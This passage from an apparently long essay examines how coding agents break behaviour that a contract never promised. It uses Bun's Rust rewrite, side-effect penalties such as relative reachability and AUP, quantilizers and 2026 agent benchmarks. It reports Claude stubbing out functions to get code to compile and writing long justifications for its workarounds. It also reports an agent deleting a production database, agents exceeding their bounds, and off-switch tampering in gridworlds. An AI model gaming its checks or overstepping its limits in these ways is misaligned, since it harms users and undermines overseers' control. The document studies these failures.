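| A project uses a very large number of long file names | Has room for 8.4 million | Has room for 270,272 |
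| A programmer edits certain web pages while viewing them | Updates the page | Reports an error |
| A user lists updates for a package called oxfmt | Shows "oxfmt" | Shows "oxfmtr" |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. For the web pages, the Zig code registered a file inside an *assertion*, a check that programmers add to catch their own mistakes. Zig ran the check in every version of the program. Rust leaves out the equivalent check in the version that users get, so that version never registered the file, although the developers' own version worked.

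The first two regressions are the closest to Hyrum's law. Few contracts would guarantee that a stray byte is ignored or that 8.4 million file names fit, but real projects ran into the lower limit. The other two broke features that were supposed to work, so they look like ordinary bugs that the tests missed.

Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size, and a good deal of unpromised behavior must have survived. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed." On 19 July Willison confirmed that the copy of Claude Code on his own computer contained the new Bun. Prisma, a company that had run into a memory leak in the old version, ran the same test on both versions. The old one passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the new one stayed below about 120 MiB for 4,096 rounds. Both cases are favorable,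 though, because Claude Code is a single client whose owner also owns Bun, and Prisma was checking for problems it already knew about.

The count of 19 also came before most users had the new version. The first stable release, described in *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 August. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) announced fixes for another 202 issues. Some of these issues may have come from the translation, but others may be older bugs or faults in new features.

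A user whose program breaks after upgrading to Bun 1.4 can't easily tell whether the translation to Rust caused it, because there were so many other changes. In the critical post *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a longtime user annoyed mainly by repeated delays, counts 15,800 changes by Bun's automated account in a single month before the release.

### Bearing on the argument about optimizers

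The 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not judge are good evidence for the argument's first premise, that a contract leaves some observable behavior open. They don't show that anybody depends on that behavior, because a benchmark has no clients. The projects that use Bun and ran into its lower limit on file names give some support to the second premise, that clients do depend on it.

According to the third premise, an optimizer will change whatever the contract leaves open if that raises its score. The clearest example comes from the middle of the Bun project, when the translated code did not yet *compile*, or turn into a working program, and Sumner asked Claude to fix this. Claude replaced functions that caused errors with stubs, placeholders that don't do the function's work. This brought the code closer to compiling but removed behavior that the request hadn't mentioned. Claude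 also wrote long comments justifying its workarounds, so Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

Performance work is also relevant because speed gives an agent a clear score to raise. Ferdous and colleagues found that agents' performance patches contained potential breaking changes more than four times as often as humans' did. This supports the premise only weakly. The human rate may be based on few patches, because features make up so much of the human sample, and they did not check whether the changed signatures made anything faster.

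Most of the differences Wang and colleagues found don't look like an optimizer exploiting a gap in the tests. The most common kind, 36 of the 77, arose because the agent and the human made the same change in different ways. The agent would presumably have passed the tests with either version, so it had nothing to gain from choosing its own. Such differences can still break a client, for the same reason that replacing one programmer's code with another's can.

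The Bun project counts against the fourth premise, that avoiding harm requires predicting effects outside the code. The agents preserved most of Bun's behavior by comparing it with the old version. Comparing the two versions on more inputs, such as text with a stray byte, could also have caught some of the regressions. But nobody can compare them on every possible input, and knowledge of the users helps in choosing which inputs to try. The limit on file names fell because an agent wrote a temporary value of 64 where the old code used at least 2,048. Someone who knew how large real projects get would have had more reason to question that value.

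None of these studies followed a system through training, so none of them tests the fifth premise, that selecting systems for avoiding harm gives them aims outside the code.

Researchers could test the third premise more directly by giving an agent the same library and tests in two versions of a task, one in which reordering the results saves memory and one in which it doesn't. If the agent changed the order much more often in the first version, the score would be causing the change. If it changed the order equally often in both, it would probably just be writing the code its own way.

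## Limiting an optimizer's effects outside its task

The grocer's front page loses its photograph whether an agent reorders a set to raise its score or only as a result of how it wrote the code. The new order is a *side effect*, a change that the objective neither requires nor rules out. AI safety researchers have looked for ways to discourage side effects in general, without listing everything an optimizer should leave alone. Such a method would suit a provider that can't list all the clients its changes might affect.

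### The vase in the robot's path

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can think of every such possibility. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the present state of a room tends to reflect what people want. The same reasoning applies to software in use, because its present behavior tends to reflect what its users want.

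The simplest remedy that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers is a penalty on the distance between the present state of the world and its initial state. The paper calls this very naive, because a robot would resist every change, including changes that people make. The distance also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan is constantly changing if the description includes the position of its blades, but not if it includes only whether the fan is on.

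The same problem arises in software. A penalty on every observable difference, down to the line numbers in error messages, would rule out nearly all edits. But if the description leaves out the order of the set, the penalty permits version B, which saves one more unit of memory than version A but breaks 1,000 clients.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much harder an action makes it to reach other states. They wanted a robot to spare the vase but still break eggs when somebody asks for an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible acts would forbid both, so they subtract a penalty that a large reward can outweigh:

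*r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *s′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state after the agent's action, and *s′* is a *baseline* state for comparison, such as the state if the agent had done nothing. The number *β* sets the weight of the penalty *d*, which is

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*S* is the set of all possible states, |*S*| is their number, and the sum runs over every state *x* in *S*. *R*(*s*; *x*), the reachability of *x* from *s*, is *γ*^*N* if the agent's shortest route from *s* to *x* takes *N* steps, and 0 if there is no route. Here *γ* is a number above 0 and at most 1. When chance is involved, *R* is the expected value of *γ*^*N* under the agent's best plan. Because of the maximum with 0, only losses of reachability count.

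Suppose the set has three possible states. In the *old* state it returns the old order. In the *switchable* state it returns the new order, but the provider has kept the old code. In the *final* state it returns the new order and every copy of the old code is gone. The agent can get from old or switchable to either of the other states in one step, but it can't leave final. With *γ* = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

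| From | To old | To switchable | To final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Switchable | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Final | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is the old state. Moving to the switchable state lowers the reachability of the old state by 0.1 and lowers nothing else, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Moving to the final state lowers the reachability of the old state by 1 and of the switchable state by 0.9, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. If the final state saves 3 units of memory, the switchable state saves 2.8, and *β* is 1, then the final state scores 2.37 and the switchable state scores 2.77. The agent therefore chooses the switchable state, which keeps the old code.

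### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, built on this idea but replaced states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. The method, AUP for short, penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could achieve them:

*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

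In this formula, *s* is the state before the action, *a* is the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the task. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and pursued that goal from then on, with later rewards discounted. Both sums run over all auxiliary goals. The second sum keeps the penalty on the same scale whatever units the goals use, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

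Suppose the set of auxiliary goals includes one that gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the old order, and another that gives 1 for every step that ends with the new order. If each step's reward is worth 0.9 times the previous step's, receiving 1 at every step forever is worth 10, and starting one step late is worth 9.

| Action in the old state | Best score, old order | Best score, new order | Total change |
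|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Reorder, keep the old code | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Reorder, delete the old code | 0 | 10 | 11 |

Dividing by 19, the total for doing nothing, gives penalties of 0.11 and 0.58. With *λ* = 1, the agent again keeps the old code, which scores 2.69 against 2.42 for the alternative.

Unlike Krakovna and colleagues' formula, Turner and colleagues' also penalizes gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals. This is meant to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that does so can achieve more of almost any goal than one that people have switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hold back desirable changes.

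### Blocking other people's changes

A badly chosen baseline can give the agent an incentive to cause side effects. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, many states become permanently unreachable. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent receives a penalty for the loss of those states, which it can avoid by taking the dish off the belt.

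A coding agent would have a similar incentive. Suppose another team irreversibly changes the hash function to prevent hash flooding while the agent is compacting the set's table. If the agent's baseline is yesterday's code, it loses points for the other team's change and can score higher by blocking it.

The *inaction* baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted, since the customer would then have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is whole. It can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Likewise, an agent that has to save customer records from a scheduled deletion might save them, collect its reward and then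 delete them itself.

Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step, so that the agent is penalized only once for each effect. This *stepwise inaction* baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent adds a change to tomorrow's release, nothing is different today. To detect the later effect, the agent has to simulate what would happen next with and without its action, which requires a model of the world outside the contract.

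Doing nothing can also be dangerous, which makes it a poor baseline for measuring an agent's effects. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a car on a winding road will crash if its driver stops steering, so an agent judged against doing nothing gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a coding agent is halfway through moving a database and stopping would take the web shop offline, further damage to the shop may add little to the penalty. Amodei and colleagues suggested using a safe but imperfect course of action as the baseline. For most software changes, the obvious choice is to leave the current version running.

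### Results in gridworlds

Both teams tested their penalties in *gridworlds*, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. One gridworld, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), is based on the box-pushing game Sokoban. The shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves the box movable.

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes in each world and scored their behavior from 0 (the unwanted behavior) to 1 (the best behavior). In the box world, the agent scored 0 with no penalty and close to 1 with either relative reachability or AUP, whichever baseline was used. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but both penalties lowered this to 0 when the baseline was the starting state. The team chose *β* separately for each world using a score of the designer's true preferences, which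 the agent never saw. A provider would have no such score for its hidden clients.

Turner and colleagues used five worlds:

| Task | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal without trapping a crate | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Reach the goal without bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Leave the off-switch alone | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Save a vase without putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
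| Reach the goal without stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" attributes AUP's advantage to the stepwise baseline and the penalty on gains, and predicts that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same choices. The best agent had a perfect model of each world. A version that learned without one interfered with the off-switch.

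Turner and colleagues generated 30 auxiliary goals at random in each trial, but as few as five were enough to prevent side effects, even though nobody had told the agent that crates or people mattered. When *λ* was above 1, however, the agent never finished the task, because finishing would end the episode and leave it unable to achieve any of the auxiliary goals.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Turner and others later got good results with a single auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a more complex simulated world. The original form of relative reachability is harder to scale because it compares every pair of states. A program with only 30 on/off settings has about a billion states and 10^18 pairs.

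### What a lost option misses

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself can still do. The agent can restore the old order in one step, so the penalty for reordering the set is small, even though the grocer can't edit the provider's code. In the relative reachability example, reordering with the old code kept scores 2.77, more than the 2 units version A saves without changing the order. Even if version A had no penalty, the agent would choose it only if *β* exceeded 24. At that weight, the agent would also reject an equally good reordering that no client would notice. With *γ* = 1, a change the agent can fully reverse has no penalty, so no *β* would be large enough.

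Keeping changes reversible is still useful, since a staged release depends on the provider being able to restore the old version. It also addresses some of the worst accidents with coding agents. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, mention an agent in the Cursor editor that erased the production database of the company PocketOS, along with a backup on the same volume. A penalty on lost options would be large for this deletion, provided the agent knew there was no other copy.

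The auxiliary goals would have to include the grocer's own goals to protect the grocer. Turner and colleagues suggest something similar for a factory robot, which could first learn to handle vases and make widgets and then be penalized for anything that interferes with those jobs. For the set, the auxiliary goals could be to pass the clients' tests, but somebody would have to find the clients that depend on its order. If one client in 10,000 does, a random sample of 30 would include a dependent client about 0.3% of the time.

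*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says that an agent has to understand the value of everything in its environment to avoid negative side effects. The success of random goals suggests that this claim is too strong for damage that interferes with many goals at once, such as a broken machine. The claim is closer to the truth when clients depend on behavior the program never promised, because that behavior may matter to one client and nobody else. Goals drawn at random over every detail of the program would be sensitive to the order, but also to the line numbers.

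An agent could also try to predict which parts of a system a change will affect. *Software World Models* (2026) compared trained models with a simple method that follows explicit, typed links. The simple method did better on direct effects and the trained models did better on hidden ones. Even so, 482 of the 565 effects that the trained models missed (85%) were ones that the typed links did not reach. (The counts combine nine trained versions, so the same effect can appear several times.)

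### Counting other people's losses

Amodei and colleagues considered side effects a stand-in for harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues took this up and put other agents directly into the objective. When their agent finishes its task in state *s′*, its last reward includes an extra term, which together with its own reward gives

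*α*₁ · *r* + *γ* · *α*₂ · Σ *P*(*V*) · *V*(*s′*)

Each *V* is one possible account of what others want, and *V*(*s′*) is how well they could do from *s′* if that account is right. *P*(*V*) is the probability that it is right, and the sum runs over all the accounts. The weights *α*₁ and *α*₂ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count, and *γ* again discounts the future.

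They tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents each have to build a box, and both need the only key to a factory. In one experiment the agents worked at the same time, and the first received a share *α*₂ of the second's reward:

| Weight on the other agent | First agent's behavior | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
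| From 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a very small weight is enough. Many side effects in software may be just as easy to avoid. For example, an agent could keep the old order using almost no extra memory.

With a large weight, the agent also helps others without being asked. In another experiment, one agent had a garden on the shortest path to the exit. When the garden owner's interests counted ten times as much as anyone else's, the acting agent took a penalty of 50 to build a fence around the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. The acting agent resembles the optimizer that edits strangers' programs to fit the new order. To discourage unrequested help, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version that penalizes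 losses but doesn't reward gains. In that version, the agent left a shared doll where it was, because moving it closer to most of the others would have moved it away from one of them.

A considerate agent has to know what others want, but it doesn't need to know who each of them is. An estimate that one client in 10,000 depends on the order of a set's elements might be enough. Surveys like those with NonDex could provide a rough estimate for set order, but not for timing or error text. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to get realistic estimates in general. They also note that different agents' rewards may be on different scales, so somebody would have to decide how many failed tests equal one sponsor's refund.

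### Quantilizers

Instead of changing the objective, a developer can limit how hard the system optimizes. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from a group of good options instead of always taking the best one. It starts from a base distribution *P*, such as the probability that an ordinary programmer would write each possible patch. It ranks the patches by score, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction *q* of the total probability, and draws one of those in proportion to *P*. The probability of any patch *x* is then at most

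*P*(*x*)/*q*

Suppose one ordinary patch in 1,000 reorders the set. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer reorders it at most once in 100 tasks, even if reordering saves the most memory. In that case, a maximizer would reorder the set every time it found such a patch. The quantilizer's limit holds even if it has no information that the order matters. A coding agent that generates ten patches and keeps the best has a similar limit, because the chance that any of the ten reorders the set is at most ten times the chance for one.

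*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, while a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one. The paper leaves open where a trusted heap comes from. Ordinary patches also break clients, as Cloudflare's did, and a quantilizer only limits harm relative to the harm those patches do. If ordinary patches break two clients on average, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may break up to 20 on average. Its designer therefore has to know how much harm ordinary patches do outside the contract, but not which clients they affect.

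Limiting optimization also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as unlikely to be a cost-effective safety measure, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, even where planning is harmless. That objection is weaker for the set, whose provider might be willing to use a little more memory.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Gridworlds have few states and fixed rules, while a language-model agent can write almost any file or message. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the AUP penalty to coding agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from other models or simple checks. The adapted penalty can catch a change in ordering only if the change affects at least one of those scores.

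Several benchmarks from 2026 instead define side effects as changes the user did not authorize. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Its designers listed the changes each request authorized, and a program flagged any others. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer, and an agent that also comments on the linked internal ticket has made an unauthorized change.

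Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and 8.4% for the others. It was 12.8% among runs that achieved the goal, but ambiguous tasks automatically counted as achieved. Excluding those tasks, it was 4.1%. Rates by model ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models may do better.

Qu and colleagues tested whether stating the limits helps. They gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying up a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. When the prompt spelled out what the agent could touch, Claude Code never exceeded those limits. When they removed only that statement, it exceeded them in 17.1% of the paired scenarios. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent that can read the limits doesn't have to infer them. The result is good news for providers,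 since limits that can be written down seem to work.

These benchmarks mostly catch agents that change the wrong thing. An agent that reorders the set edits only the file the provider asked it to edit, so a list of permitted files would not flag it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) comes closer to Hyrum's law because it examines changes inside functions. Agents rarely changed signatures without being asked, with rates below 5% almost everywhere, but they made unintended changes to function bodies in up to 59% of cases. A function may still behave as before after its body changes.

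*The Verification Horizon* (2026) scores coding agents in a way that resembles a penalty on lost options. It rates them from 0 to 4 on whether they changed only what was necessary, and separately on how easily the user could undo the changes. Version B could get full marks on both, since it might be a short patch that anyone can reverse.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) counts an outcome as unintended only if, among other conditions, a careful agent could have done the task without causing it and the outcome violates a normal expectation. Version B meets the first condition, because version A also saves memory. The second is harder to judge, since some programmers expect a set to keep its order and others know not to.

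### Asking before changing

An agent that can't tell whether a behavior matters can ask its supervisor. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed a method for this in 2018, which Krakovna and colleagues describe briefly. The designer lists some features of the world that the agent may change freely, and the agent asks about others. For the set, the designer would list memory use but not the order, so the agent would ask about the order.

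Suppose the agent can ask the provider whether clients depend on the order. It thinks it equally likely that 1,000 do and that none do, and each broken client lowers the score by 0.01. Version B then scores −7 or 3, an average of −2, so an agent that doesn't ask chooses version A and scores 2. If the provider knows the answer, an agent that asks can choose B when it is safe and A when it isn't, for an average of 2.5. Asking therefore raises the average score by the equivalent of half a unit of memory, but it gains nothing if the provider has no idea.

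An agent that asks a person needs to know less about the outside world than one using the other methods, but the person needs to know more. A person can also carefully answer only a limited number of questions, and a release that changes 50 behaviors could raise 50 questions.

Current agents often don't ask even when they should. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* were told to ask about ambiguous requests instead of guessing, but still went ahead in 38.8% of those runs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained agents learned to ask which contact a user meant. It cites research that traces such guessing to training to predict the next word, which teaches a model to fill in missing details. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) warns that an agent's own judgment is increasingly the only check between an instruction and an irreversible side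 effect.

Software around the model can force it to stop and ask before continuing. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands, which does this, exceeded its bounds in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which ran with more permissive settings, did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate varied from 1.1% to 27.7% across the products, though they also differ in ways other than their permission settings.

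A general request for permission to continue doesn't help much if the person approving it doesn't see what is at stake. Cloudflare's engineers might have been able to tell an agent whether aliases had to come first in a DNS answer, because they had once put aliases first on purpose. But a request to save memory doesn't look ambiguous, so the agent might not have thought to ask.
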